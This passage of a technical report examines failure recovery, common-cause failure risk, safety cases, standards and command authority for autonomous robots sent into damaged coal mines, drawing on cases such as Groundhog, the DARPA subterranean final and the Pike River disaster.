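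The robot flooded close to the entrance, and the team could use it again. If the same leak had happened a kilometre in, they might have lost the robot. Rescuers could find such faults early by sending a robot a short way into water or mud and inspecting it before a longer trip, if they have time.

In May 2003, the robot Groundhog entered the abandoned Mathies mine near Pittsburgh by itself. *A Campaign in Autonomous Mine Mapping* (Baker, Morris and colleagues, 2004) describes eight successful trips there. Groundhog had to work without communications and with "little chance of rescue", so it was fully autonomous by the definitions used here. It could not ask a person for help, which is CoSTAR's last resort. Its designers treated a dependable means of recovering from failure as a basic requirement, along with a tough machine and reliable software.

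A robot that reaches a dead end has to be able to get out the way it came. Groundhog weighed 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms), which made it hard to turn round in a narrow passage. Its successor, Cave Crawler, was smaller and lighter and could spin on the spot, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Mapping the Mines*. A robot that can't do that may have to reverse out, so it needs to detect obstacles behind it as well as in front.

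Eight trips without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that reliability is at least 69 per cent. Even that assumes there were no failed trips. All eight were in the same abandoned mine, where there had been no recent explosion. They show that a robot can explore a real mine without human help, but they are weak evidence that it could do so where the roof is still falling and the water is still rising.

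### Whether spares make a team safer

The usual argument for sending a team is that one robot can take over when another fails. Suppose each of two robots has a 30 per cent chance of failing during a mission, roughly in line with the losses in the DARPA final. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3).

Underground, they may not be independent. A common-cause failure is one condition, such as water or dust, that disables several robots at once. The beta-factor model represents this with a single number, β, which is the share of each robot's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole team. If each robot fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

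βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp is the chance that a shared cause disables both robots, and ((1 − β)p)² is the chance that each fails for a separate reason. If half of all failures have a shared cause, the result is 0.15 + 0.15² = 0.1725, or about 17 per cent, which is nearly twice the figure for independent failures.

The difference grows with the size of the team:

| Robots | All fail, if independent | All fail, β = 0.1 | All fail, β = 0.5 |
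|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 15.0% |

With β at 0.5, adding robots cannot bring the risk below 15 per cent, because the shared cause disables all of them. Three robots with a β of 0.1 are better than five with a β of 0.5. Rescuers can lower β by using robots with different sensors, software and ways of moving, and by sending them along different routes where possible.

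The model is crude, since a real hazard may disable some robots and spare others, and the DARPA final produced too few failures to estimate β. But shared causes did occur. Two CERBERUS robots got stuck against moving obstacles in the same hour because they had the same rule for retracing their steps. In another team's run, a brief power cut at the base made the operator lose half of the display and contact with most of the robots, although the robots and their radio network kept running on batteries, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments*. Failures close together in time can also be unrelated, as when MARBLE's two robots failed three minutes apart for different reasons.

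A spare must also be able to do the failed robot's job. If the only robot with an arm breaks down, three more scouts cannot clear the debris.

Spare robots may not make a search safer, even when they make it more likely to succeed. A single robot has a 30 per cent chance of breaking down, and if failures are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one in a team of five will. On average, a team of five would leave one or two failed robots in the mine. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the robots stop and who has to get past them.

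### What a dead robot does to a rescue

William "Red" Whittaker, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *Mapping the Mines* that robots avoid the long deliberation over whether to risk rescuers' lives. He said that at Sago, a robot "might have driven quickly and uneventfully to the trapped miners". MSHA sent a robot into Sago, but it got stuck on the rails. He also leaves out the people who follow the robot in and have to deal with it if it breaks down.

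Most obviously, a failed robot can block the way. V2 is 29 inches wide and 58 inches long. A rescue team carrying a stretcher could walk round it in a wide coal mine passage, or use a parallel one, but it might fill the only gap in a half-collapsed tunnel. Robots are also especially likely to get stuck in narrow places, where a failed one does the most harm. NIOSH's remote-controlled Mule might be able to drag one out, but V2 weighs more than the 1,000-pound carrying capacity that rescuers asked for in the Mule.

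A failed robot may also be dangerous in gas. Unless its battery is flat, a falling rock could crush the battery and start a fire. A robot that has gone silent may still be running. CERBERUS's supervisor did not realise that the robot stuck out of contact was still working. In a mine, such a robot could be driving its motors against a rock while methane builds up around it. After a set number of failed attempts to free itself, a robot should therefore switch off its motors without waiting for an order.

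The third danger is that people will go in to fetch the failed robot. It may have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it may hold the only pictures of the area beyond. At Crandall Canyon, the crew spent time trying to free a jammed robot before abandoning it. Managers can reduce the temptation by agreeing before launch that the robot is expendable, and by having robots send or copy their findings often.

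Another robot can sometimes collect those findings without moving the failed one. In CoSTAR's second preliminary run, a walking robot lost contact and fell 80 seconds later, with 22 messages about possible finds still unsent. A second walking robot later approached it, collected some of the data and delivered ten of the messages to the base. This worked because the fallen robot's computer and radio were still running. A robot that shuts everything down to avoid igniting gas could not pass on its data this way unless it had a small memory and radio that were safe to leave on.

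### Waiting, sending another robot or giving up

When a robot stops responding, rescuers should first check whether anyone could be near it, what the last gas and water readings were, and whether people need the passage it is in. If they still have a link, they can also check its tilt, battery level and latest pictures.

| Option | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Wait | The robot is still within its time limit, or is probably restarting; the water and gas around it are not known to be rising; nobody's survival depends on a quick answer |
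| Send a second robot | There is a useful job for it to do; the cause of the failure is known and unlikely to stop it too, or it can take another route; it is approved for the gas it may meet; it can turn round if the way is blocked |
| Abandon the first robot | The cause is unknown or still present; people can get past the robot or don't need the passage; its data is not worth the loss of another machine |

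Waiting needs a deadline, or it can continue simply because nobody wants to make a decision. Proxima's rule for waypoints could be adapted for this:

deadline = k × distance / speed

where k is a safety margin greater than 1. A robot that is 300 metres away and travels at half a metre per second needs ten minutes to return. With k at 1.5, rescuers would wait 15 minutes after it was due to start back. If it is late, they should assume it has failed, although it may still turn up and should not meet people in a narrow passage.

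Before sending a second robot, rescuers need to consider that it may fail for the same reason as the first. In the example with β at 0.5, each robot starts with a 30 per cent chance of failing. Once the first has failed for an unknown reason, the chance that an identical robot will also fail on the same mission rises to 0.1725/0.3, or about 58 per cent. If the second fails too, the chance that a third will fail is about 89 per cent. After two failures on one route, rescuers should usually not send another robot of the same type unless they have found the cause.

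A second robot can stop short of the first robot's last known position, photograph the spot from a distance and try to collect the first robot's data by radio. Treating that position as a hazard also makes the second robot less likely to fail there too. If someone may be alive nearby, managers can accept a higher risk of losing the second robot, provided that its failure would not block the person's way out or otherwise endanger them.

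Rescuers who abandon a robot should order it to shut down if they can, mark its position on the team's map, and record what battery it carries and the last gas reading near it. People who come across it later should assume it is still powered. Nobody should go beyond the fresh air base just to retrieve it. If rescuers reach the robot during their normal advance, they can move it once they have tested the air and made the area safe. That may take a long time, and at Pike River it took ten years.

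The difficult case is a failed robot that blocks the only way to a survivor. Rescuers can't abandon it there, and waiting may be fatal. They may have to send in a machine that can drag it, or even people. They should weigh the risk against the survivor's chances and ignore the value of the robot. Designers could help by fitting an accessible towing point and a way to release the tracks or wheels so that the robot rolls without power.

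### Failures nobody planned for

All the checks described so far are for failures that someone has already thought of. Thierauf and Scheutz point out that robots' recovery strategies are often fixed responses to problems their developers expected. The hardest unanswered question is how a robot could recognise a failure it was not designed to recognise.

In CoSTAR's first preliminary run, a camera hardware fault disabled the system that reported objects, but the robots continued to explore successfully. The team scored one point. In a real search, robots with this fault could cover an entire mine without reporting any of the people in it.

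In another example, one of CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's tracked robots turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all the radio relays it was carrying. The engineers had left the relays out of the software's model of the robot's shape, so according to the model there was enough room to turn. Software that uses this model to check for collisions cannot detect errors in the model.

Thierauf and Scheutz want robots to connect each fault with its cause, the conditions in which it occurs and its effect on the task, so that they can plan around it. For example, if switching on one device repeatedly cuts power to a sensor, the robot could stop using the two together. Thierauf and Scheutz leave building such a system to future work. It would be harder to use in a rescue, where a robot may not survive a fault often enough to find the pattern, and its software may be unable to represent a completely new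 kind of fault.

Raising an alarm whenever anything looks unusual is simpler, but it would cause many false alarms because almost everything looks unusual in a mine after an explosion. Suppose the software checks the robot once a second and each check has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in an hour would be 30 per cent. If each alarm made the robot stop or turn back, many searches would end early for no reason.

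Rescuers can catch some unforeseen failures by testing whether a robot can do its whole job. They could put a warm mannequin just inside the entrance and let a robot continue only if it reports the mannequin in the right place. This would expose a dead camera, a crashed detector or a badly wrong map, but not a fault that starts later, when the robot is out of contact. Robots could also check each other when they meet, by comparing gas readings or testing whether each can detect the other, though two robots with the same gas sensor fault might give matching wrong readings.

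## Arguing that a robot team is safe enough to send

Rescue managers deciding whether to send robots into a damaged mine may have a certificate for each robot, test results from an underground course and a plan for lost contact. They still have to judge whether this is enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement so that others can check it. Researchers have drafted a safety case for an imagined AI robot at a nuclear site, and others have formally verified the design of a tunnel inspection robot. Both projects depend on knowing the robot's working conditions, which rescuers seldom know after an explosion.

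### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "V2 can scout the first 500 metres of this mine without putting anyone at unacceptable risk". That is too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. One of these might be "V2 will not ignite methane", with the robot's certificate as evidence. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Here, engineers would have to show that the certificate still covers the robot, including any equipment added since 2004.

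*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) outlines a safety case whose top claim is that the robot is "adequately safe" for its task. The supporting claims are that the developers compared other options, identified the hazards, derived safety requirements from them and met those requirements. Two more cover the site's safety management and compliance with standards and good practice. The hazards must be specific to the task and the place, so a general study of how a robot behaves is not enough.

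A safety case also has to state its assumptions. At the workshop with UK regulators that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, participants wanted these assumptions to cover the robot and its surroundings. They also wanted evidence about fallback modes, and tests showing that the AI and the safety systems are independent. If the same program steers a robot and decides when to switch it off because of gas, a single fault could make both fail.

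The size of a safety case depends on the harm the robot could do. RAIN, a UK research programme on robotics and AI for the nuclear industry, used a robot called Vega at the Dounreay nuclear site. Vega's safety case was relatively simple because the only significant hazard was contamination of the robot itself. A robot that might ignite methane near trapped miners needs a much longer safety case.

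### As low as reasonably practicable

UK safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Anderson and Dennis explain that this means taking every reasonable measure. Developers should follow established good practice first, and weigh costs against benefits only where no suitable practice exists. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances.

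The usual legal test of what is reasonable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal miner's death. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Anderson and Dennis do not discuss taking risks to save lives. A rescue changes the calculation because trapped people may die during the time spent on safety measures. Suppose four miners are trapped, and each hour of delay lowers each miner's chance of survival by half a percentage point. An hour's delay then adds 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 expected deaths. Suppose also that six rescuers are at an underground fresh air base, and that the robot has a 1 per cent chance of causing an explosion that would kill all ten people. If an hour spent checking the robot's seals halves that chance, it prevents 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 expected deaths,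 so the check is worth making. A second hour that lowered the chance only from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent would not be worthwhile, because it would prevent 0.01 expected deaths and add 0.02.

The legal test is designed to favour safety over money. That makes less sense when either choice puts lives at risk, so managers would do better to compare the two risks directly.

This reasoning can justify skipping a check during an emergency, but it does not excuse developers who could have made the check beforehand. Testing the Pike River army robot in water a year earlier would not have delayed the effort to reach the trapped men. Most of the work of making a rescue robot's risk as low as reasonably practicable should therefore be done before an accident happens.

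### What the standards and guides cover

The closest standard by subject is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO confirmed this second edition in 2024. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous mining machines, on the surface or underground, but not to remote control by itself, so it would not cover V2.

The first edition of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), now withdrawn, required a way to stop every machine from a safe distance and a person to intervene before a stopped machine could move again. The machines worked in a designated zone, and the site controlled access to it. The 2019 edition kept sections on stopping, terrain maps, communications and access. These arrangements suit a working mine with driverless trucks, but after an explosion, a stop command may not reach a robot, and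 survivors may be walking out through the zone.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The latest edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), allows developers to assess a team of vehicles as one system, as long as this does not make any single vehicle less safe. That condition protects passengers and people nearby, but rescuers may want to sacrifice one robot to keep the others in contact. The standard also leaves out the risks that human operators add or remove, which are a large part of the safety problem under supervised autonomy.

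UL 4600 contains long checklists to help developers notice gaps in their safety arguments. The lists in the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), were for light road vehicles. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A developer of mine robots would have to add items such as roof falls, coal dust and casualties.

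IEC 61508 applies to electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as a cut-off that removes a robot's power in methane. It sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only when needed, level 2 allows no more than one failure in 100 demands. By the earlier calculation for test runs, engineers would need 299 demands without a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. The standard can help them build a dependable cut-off, but it cannot help decide whether the search is worth the risk.

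The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The new software part clarifies the requirements on formal methods, which use mathematics to check a design, and adds an annex of guidance on data-driven systems.

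The University of York publishes two guides that cover autonomy in more detail. One of them, AMLAS, covers components that learn from data, such as software that detects people in pictures. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. It has six stages and includes ready-made patterns for the safety case, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers have to justify their training data as well as their test results. For a rescue robot, that would mean finding or making realistic pictures of people covered in mud and dust.

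*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* covers the whole autonomous system (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022; updated to version 1.1 in July 2026 by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues). Under SACE, developers must show that their tests cover all relevant aspects of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The 2022 version also has a stage on keeping the system safe outside those conditions, which a rescue team would probably need most.

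RAIN's guide, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021), is the only one of the six written specifically for hazardous environments. It recommends keeping remote control as a backup and treating the control link as part of the system. It also recommends that developers show that people can safely reach or remove the robot even if it fails completely, and that nobody go near a robot until its developers have shown that it cannot harm them in any circumstances. The last two recommendations are hard to follow in underground rescue, because the robot has to approach injured people and rescuers may be unable to reach it for days.

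| Guide | Latest edition | Possible use in a rescue safety case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 17757 | Second, 2019 | Stopping and supervising robots while contact lasts |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Finding gaps in the case for robots out of contact |
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Gas cut-offs, timers and emergency stops |
| AMLAS | 2021 guidance, still on offer | Software that detects people or hazards |
| SACE | Version 1.1, 2026 | Organising the case for the whole system |
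| RAIN principles | White paper, 2021 | Dividing safety functions from less predictable AI |

### An imagined robot in a nuclear pond

Anderson and Dennis's imagined robot, based very loosely on a real floating craft, surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel more than 10 metres deep. The hazards include a hydrogen explosion at the surface and a breakdown that makes the robot impossible to retrieve, but the safety case concentrates on collisions with the pond or its contents. The researchers put the radiation dose from a collision at less than 2 millisieverts, less than an average person receives from natural sources in a year.

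Anderson and Dennis offer two ways to control this risk. The simpler one surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts the power to the propellers. The robot cannot then steer around the obstacle, but the guard is simple enough that engineers can predict what it will do and estimate how often it will fail. They were reasonably certain that developers could already use it. The robot would still have to avoid most obstacles by itself, because frequent stops would wear out the parts and tempt operators to disable the guard.

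In the more advanced design, the robot can take evasive action when either a learned image classifier or a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor detects an obstacle. The second sensor would help less in a mine, where dust could block a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

A program with explicit rules then chooses how to avoid the obstacle. Engineers can examine these rules with a model checker, software that tests whether a property holds in every state a model can reach. Anderson and Dennis knew of no checker that could verify both the program's actual code and its timing, so they suggested a timer that stops the robot if it takes too long to respond.

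Anderson and Dennis made no safety claim that depended on the learned classifier, and in 2023 they considered the tools for the advanced design too immature to use. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) have since put a separate, formally verifiable safety system on a real wheeled robot for nuclear inspection, but it covers only one safety requirement. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a way to turn model-checking results for a nuclear inspection robot into evidence for its safety case.

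The pond case is a template, and some of its evidence is placeholders because the robot does not exist. For a real robot, the UK nuclear regulator would expect evidence of a well-controlled development process and independent checks of the finished software on its own hardware. A robot improvised during an emergency, as at Crandall Canyon, would have neither.

### What researchers proved about a tunnel robot

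The Subterranean Tunnel Autonomous Inspection Robot (ST_AIR) is closer to rescue work. In *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*, Rafiq, Bishop, Watson and colleagues (2026) started with a hazard analysis and worked out how the robot should respond to each hazard. They wrote these responses as exact logical properties, then used software to check automatically whether models of the robot's control logic satisfied them.

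In an invented example, the hazard is driving into explosive gas, and the required behaviour is to turn back when methane reaches 1 per cent. The property is that, in every sequence of events the model allows, a reading of 1 per cent or more leads to a retreat before any further command to advance. If the checker finds a sequence that breaks this rule, engineers can correct the design before building the robot.

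Rafiq and colleagues checked the mission logic and the safety logic separately, then together. The combined check matters because two correct programs can still block each other. For example, the mission program might wait for permission to move while the safety program waits for a new position report that the robot can send only after moving.

The verified models capture 29 behaviours, covering gas, incoming water, unstable slopes, corrosion and poor visibility. The proofs apply only to these models, so they do not show that a methane sensor works in dusty air, that the robot's software matches the model, or that the robot's tracks will grip when it tries to retreat. Suppose the sensor gives a correct reading 95 per cent of the time, the software matches the model in 99 per cent of situations, and the robot can carry out the command 95 per cent of the time. If these are independent, then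 even with a correct proof the robot responds correctly in only 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 89 per cent, of cases.

Proofs of this kind are still valuable because they can find mistakes that tests might miss. The York drone that did not reverse its commands had an error in its control logic, and model checkers are good at finding such errors.

Verifying a team is harder than verifying one robot. If a model of one robot has 1,000 possible states, a model of three such robots has up to 1,000³, or a billion. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that a model can have too many states for a model checker to handle. Engineers could limit the problem by restricting how the robots affect each other, for example with a fixed rule for which robot gives way in a passage.

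### When a disaster destroys the assumptions

Critics could object that these methods fail when a rescue begins. A safety case shows that a robot is safe if certain conditions hold, and a disaster can change those conditions. The nuclear inspection mission in the regulators' workshop assumed a detailed map of the points to inspect and stable radiation levels. A mine robot's developers might similarly assume an accurate plan, a known floor and working ventilation, but at Liushenyu the plans were wrong even before the explosion.

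A safety case that depends on many assumptions can be weak even if each one is probably true. If there are ten independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. If any of them is false, the robots may still be safe, but the safety case no longer shows that they are.

Adding more test conditions does not fully solve this. The University of York, describing its SCALOFT test method for mine drones, acknowledges that the number of possible situations is in principle infinite. No realistic set of tests can support a claim that a robot can cope with any depth of water and any amount of smoke.

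The best safety argument relies on limits on what the robot may do, whatever it meets. The pond robot's whiskers, for example, stop it when it touches an object, whether or not the object is on its map. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend monitors that can overrule unpredictable software, and suggest running them on separate hardware. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) describes a similar design, in which safety monitors built by traditional methods limit the behaviour of the whole system. It warns that safety functions that adapt during use would be much harder to certify.

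Some limits can work even if the robot does not know where it is. If a hardware governor holds its speed to 0.5 metres per second and a timer cuts its motors after 10 minutes, it cannot drive more than 300 metres, however wrong its map is. The speed limit also restricts how hard it can hit something. At that speed, a 90-kilogram robot has 11 joules of kinetic energy and a 590-kilogram robot has 74. Engineers can use these figures as the largest impact they have to consider, but the figures do not guarantee safety, because a light push might still bring down loose rubble.

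Engineers can test such limits more thoroughly than the robot's whole behaviour. They can cover its sensors in mud, give it a false position or crash its navigation software, and check that the timer still works. Simulation can also help. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study in which a simple simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. The study concerned software bugs, so it is little evidence that simulation would reveal problems such as worn tracks or flooded motors.

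The reply works less well when stopping is dangerous. A craft that loses power on a pond can float, but a robot that stops in a mine may block a passage or sit in rising gas. Limits on movement also don't prevent a robot from falsely reporting that a section is empty. These limits best support claims about ignition, force and distance. Claims that robots won't block routes or miss survivors need other evidence.

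### Choosing what to compare the robots with

How safe a robot seems depends on what it is compared with. Luckcuck and colleagues say a robot should do a task at least as safely as a trained operator, which is a sensible test when the robot replaces the operator. But scouting robots usually go in before a human team, so they may add a risk without reducing the risk to the team.

An example with invented figures shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose again that four miners are trapped and each hour of delay lowers each miner's chance of survival by half a percentage point. Six rescuers are waiting, this time on the surface. If they enter immediately, each has a 2 per cent chance of dying. Sending robots first takes an hour and carries a 0.5 per cent chance of an explosion that would kill the four miners. Waiting a day lowers each rescuer's risk to 0.5 per cent.

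| Choice | Expected deaths among rescuers | Expected deaths among the trapped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team enters immediately | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Robots first, halving the team's risk | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Robots first, cutting the team's risk by a quarter | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Wait a day, then send the team | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The table counts only the deaths that depend on the choice. Using robots is much better than waiting a day in both versions, but it is worth choosing over sending the team immediately only if the robots' information cuts each rescuer's risk by more than a third. At Excel No. 3, the robot showed teams what they would meet, but nobody measured how much safer this made the teams.

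If managers have already barred people from entering, the robots cause no delay. The alternative to sending them is a day of waiting without any information from robots. In this example, the robots' explosion risk adds 0.02 expected deaths, the same as one hour of delay. They are worth sending if, on average, their findings let the team enter more than an hour earlier at the same risk. Sending a robot adds danger without a benefit if its pictures would not change anyone's decision.

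The comparison should also include simpler tools, such as the borehole air samples at Pike River. An autonomous robot should be compared with the same machine under remote control on a cable. If the cable would reach far enough, autonomy needs another benefit to justify it, such as freeing the operator to look for survivors.

Adding the risks together can also make it unclear who bears them. In the example, when robots halve the team's risk, fewer people die on average, but some of the danger moves from the rescuers to the trapped miners, who cannot agree to it. The safety case should therefore give separate figures for each group. It should also explain why managers rejected the alternatives. Anderson and Dennis omit this explanation because they assume an earlier study has shown the need for a robot, but in a rescue this explanation may be the hardest part of the argument.

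Anderson and Dennis note that developers may justify a prototype partly by its long-term benefits. Murphy defended the Pike River attempt on similar grounds, arguing that rescuers could learn from a failure. But the people already trapped would bear the risk for the benefit of future miners, so the long-term benefits should carry little weight while anyone may still be alive.

### A safety case for three robots in a coal mine

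Suppose a methane explosion has damaged a coal mine with parallel passages, and miners may still be alive. Rescuers want to send two scouts of different designs and a third robot to relay their signals. The top claim could be:

"Sending these three robots along the planned route for one hour exposes people to less risk overall than any available alternative, and each remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable."

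The robots would work under supervised autonomy. They would have no arms and would not deliberately touch debris. Rescuers would stay on the surface until the hour ended and they had checked the gas readings. The team would not include drones, because Ryan and colleagues warn that a crashed drone's battery could ignite methane or coal dust even where nobody is nearby.

| Claim | Evidence that exists | Status |
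|---|---|---|
| No robot will ignite gas | Approvals of remotely controlled and partly autonomous robots | Partial: each robot needs approval with all its sensors and relays |
| Each robot stays within its limits without contact | Model checking of similar control logic; contest runs | Partial: no published trial of such a team in a damaged mine |
| A failed robot will not trap anyone | Robot sizes and mine plans | Lacking: the explosion may have closed the parallel passages |
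| Gas readings are good enough to guide the next step | Sensor tests | Partial: low oxygen and sensor height can mislead |
| One person can supervise all three | CSIRO's missions with expert operators | Partial: no smoke, casualties or mine rescuers |
| The robots will find any survivor on the route | Contest results with visible mannequins | Lacking: no detection rate for people covered in mud |
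| No single condition will disable all three | Different designs | Lacking: no measured rate of shared failures |
| Sending the robots is better than the alternatives | A few past uses of scouting robots | Lacking: no measure of how much they reduce rescuers' risk |

Engineers can deal with some gaps in the argument by claiming less. For example, if managers agree never to end a search on the grounds that the robots found nobody, engineers do not need to claim that the robots will find every survivor. They can claim instead that a missed survivor will not change the search plan, and support this with a written procedure and exercises showing that managers follow it under pressure.

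Losing all three robots is expensive, but it endangers people only if the robots ignite gas, block a route or delay the rescue. Engineers could also replace the claim about shared failures with a claim that people can get past all three robots wherever they stop. In a wide passage, they could support this with measurements of the robots and the route. If the robots have to enter a gap wide enough for only one machine, the claim fails, and the safety case should forbid that part of the mission unless managers can show that nobody will need the gap.

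Claiming less for the robots makes the mission harder to justify. If managers cannot use them to rule out survivors, and they must turn back at every narrow gap, they may bring back too little information to justify even a small chance of an explosion. The most important gap in this safety case is therefore the comparison with the alternatives. Better hardware alone cannot fill that gap, because the comparison depends on how rescuers use what the robots find. Researchers could study this in exercises by giving some mine rescue teams the robots' information and others none, then comparing how often each group enters bad air or walks under a dangerous roof.

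## Who approves the robots and who orders them in

Sending a robot into a mine takes more than a safety case. Before an accident, a regulator or certification body approves only the machine. During the rescue, whoever is in command decides whether to send it into a particular mine, by a particular route, at a particular time. Approval can be slow, but the order may have to come within hours, and it depends on who is underground and on the gas conditions. Sending in a properly approved robot may still not help the rescue. V2 was permissible when it went into Sago, but rescuers set it aside.

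### From approval to order in a US coal mine

In a US coal mine, the process starts when a manufacturer obtains MSHA's approval under Part 18, which covers ignition.

The mine operator must also designate a responsible person for each shift and submit a firefighting and evacuation plan to MSHA for approval, under a rule in the Federal Register (2003). According to MSHA, the operator's emergency response plan must explain how the operator, mine rescue teams and local emergency services will work together. To prepare for cases like Sago, where V2 was in another state for repairs, an operator could use this plan to record where the nearest approved robot is, who can drive it and how soon it could arrive.

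A mine operator has 15 minutes to notify the federal government after a death or certain other serious incidents, according to the West Virginia Office of Miners' Health, Safety and Training's *Emergency Preparedness Plan* (2020). MSHA's *Critical Item Checklist Mine Emergencies* lists ten groups to notify, including the police, families and neighbouring mines. It then covers accounting for everyone at the mine, securing the roads and setting up a command centre.

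The Mine Act, the main US mine safety law, gives the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) two ways to take control of a rescue. Section 103(j) lets MSHA "supervise and direct" the rescue if it thinks this appropriate. Section 103(k) lets an MSHA official at the mine issue safety orders, and requires the operator to get that official's approval for any plan to recover people. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission quotes both provisions.

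MSHA can quickly change a 103(j) order to a 103(k) order. After an accident at a mine run by Big Ridge, MSHA issued a 103(j) order by telephone at 5:10 a.m. and changed it to a 103(k) order at 6:28, once inspectors had arrived, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. Big Ridge argued that MSHA's action was invalid because there had been no rescue or recovery. The review commission ruled that a 103(j) order requires rescue and recovery work, the National Law Review reported. A search for missing miners would clearly meet that condition.

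According to MSHA, the command centre directs mine rescue teams. The National Mining Association's *Mine Rescue Handbook* (2016) advises limiting the number of people in the centre. To send in a robot, the command centre would write a plan giving its route, time limit and gas limits. If the MSHA official approved the plan, the team at the fresh air base would launch the robot.

V2 is unusual because MSHA certified it, owns it, and would also have to approve the plan for using it. This saves time but leaves no outside body to check whether the robot suits the mine. State officials could provide that check, since section 103(k) requires MSHA to consult them when feasible.

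### Three levels of command at Pike River

In 2010 no law or agreement in New Zealand put any organisation in charge of a large coal mine emergency. The Pike River company's plan relied on one incident controller, usually the mine manager. According to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy's *What happened at Pike River*, the site manager, Douglas White, began to follow the plan almost 45 minutes after the explosion. White then handed the role to a more junior manager and left by helicopter to check a fan. The safety manager was supposed to work with the emergency services but could not, because one of his sons was among the missing, and White did not remember giving that job to anyone else.

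About two hours after the explosion, the police decided to lead the rescue. The Royal Commission found no evidence that they had consulted the company or other agencies, and the police did not know about the company's plan. New Zealand's emergency services already shared a system with a single incident controller at the scene. The police instead set up three levels of command, with a forward commander at the mine, a superintendent in Greymouth and an assistant commissioner in Wellington. The mine's managers kept chairing meetings at the site and did not realise at first that the police were making the key decisions elsewhere.

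The police required a risk assessment for every hazardous activity. People at the mine wrote it, the superintendent and Department of Labour staff in Greymouth reviewed it, and the assistant commissioner in Wellington signed it off. Neither police officer had mining expertise. At least seven of the country's 13 mine managers with first-class coal mining certificates were at the mine, along with rescue specialists from Australia. The assistant commissioner did not convene a panel of advisers until 24 November, the day of the second explosion, and the panel lacked the expertise already available at the mine.

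Distance from the mine mattered because the gas readings needed interpretation. Most samples came from the ventilation shaft, where moving air probably diluted them, so concentrations in the workings could have been twice as high or more. A reviewer in Wellington who saw a reading of 2 per cent methane might not have known that the workings could hold 4 per cent. Extra reviewers did not guarantee a thorough assessment, as the assessments for the first army robot apparently did not cover whether it was waterproof.

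The Royal Commission concluded that this process slowed urgent decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that three levels of review take two hours each, one after another. Approval then takes six hours, compared with two for a single review at the mine. If four miners are trapped and each loses half a percentage point of survival chance per hour, the extra four hours add 4 × 4 × 0.005 = 0.08 expected deaths. The additional reviews are worthwhile only if they prevent more than 0.08 expected deaths.

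Until after the second explosion, the police also left open whether anyone could still be alive. The Royal Commission thought experts should have started assessing this on the first morning, because the answer determines whether the aim is to rescue people or recover bodies. White and an Australian specialist told the police about a machine that could make the mine's air inert. The police began preparing to bring it to New Zealand, but the response was "we don't want it in the car park", because its arrival would suggest that the rescue was over.

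### Who should have the final say

The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) wanted a single incident controller with mining expertise, chosen from an approved list and based at the mine. Mining experts would assess and review the risks there, and the police would run logistics, which everyone agreed they had done very well. In Queensland, the mine manager is the incident controller. In New South Wales, the mine operator manages the emergency and the mines inspectorate oversees it.

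The police and fire service argued that the incident controller should come from an agency expert in emergencies. What happened at Pike River partly supports their argument, since the site manager knew the mine but did not take control. A company's manager may also have friends underground, or reasons to hide faults in the mine. But an incident controller who cannot interpret gas readings depends entirely on advisers. A trained mining expert from outside the company would avoid both problems, if one could arrive in time.

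The Royal Commission also said that the Mines Rescue Service should keep its veto over re-entering the mine, because only its members would go in. That reason may not apply to a robot, since nobody enters with it. The rescue team should also have a veto over launching a robot if an explosion could reach its members at the fresh air base.

### What European law covers

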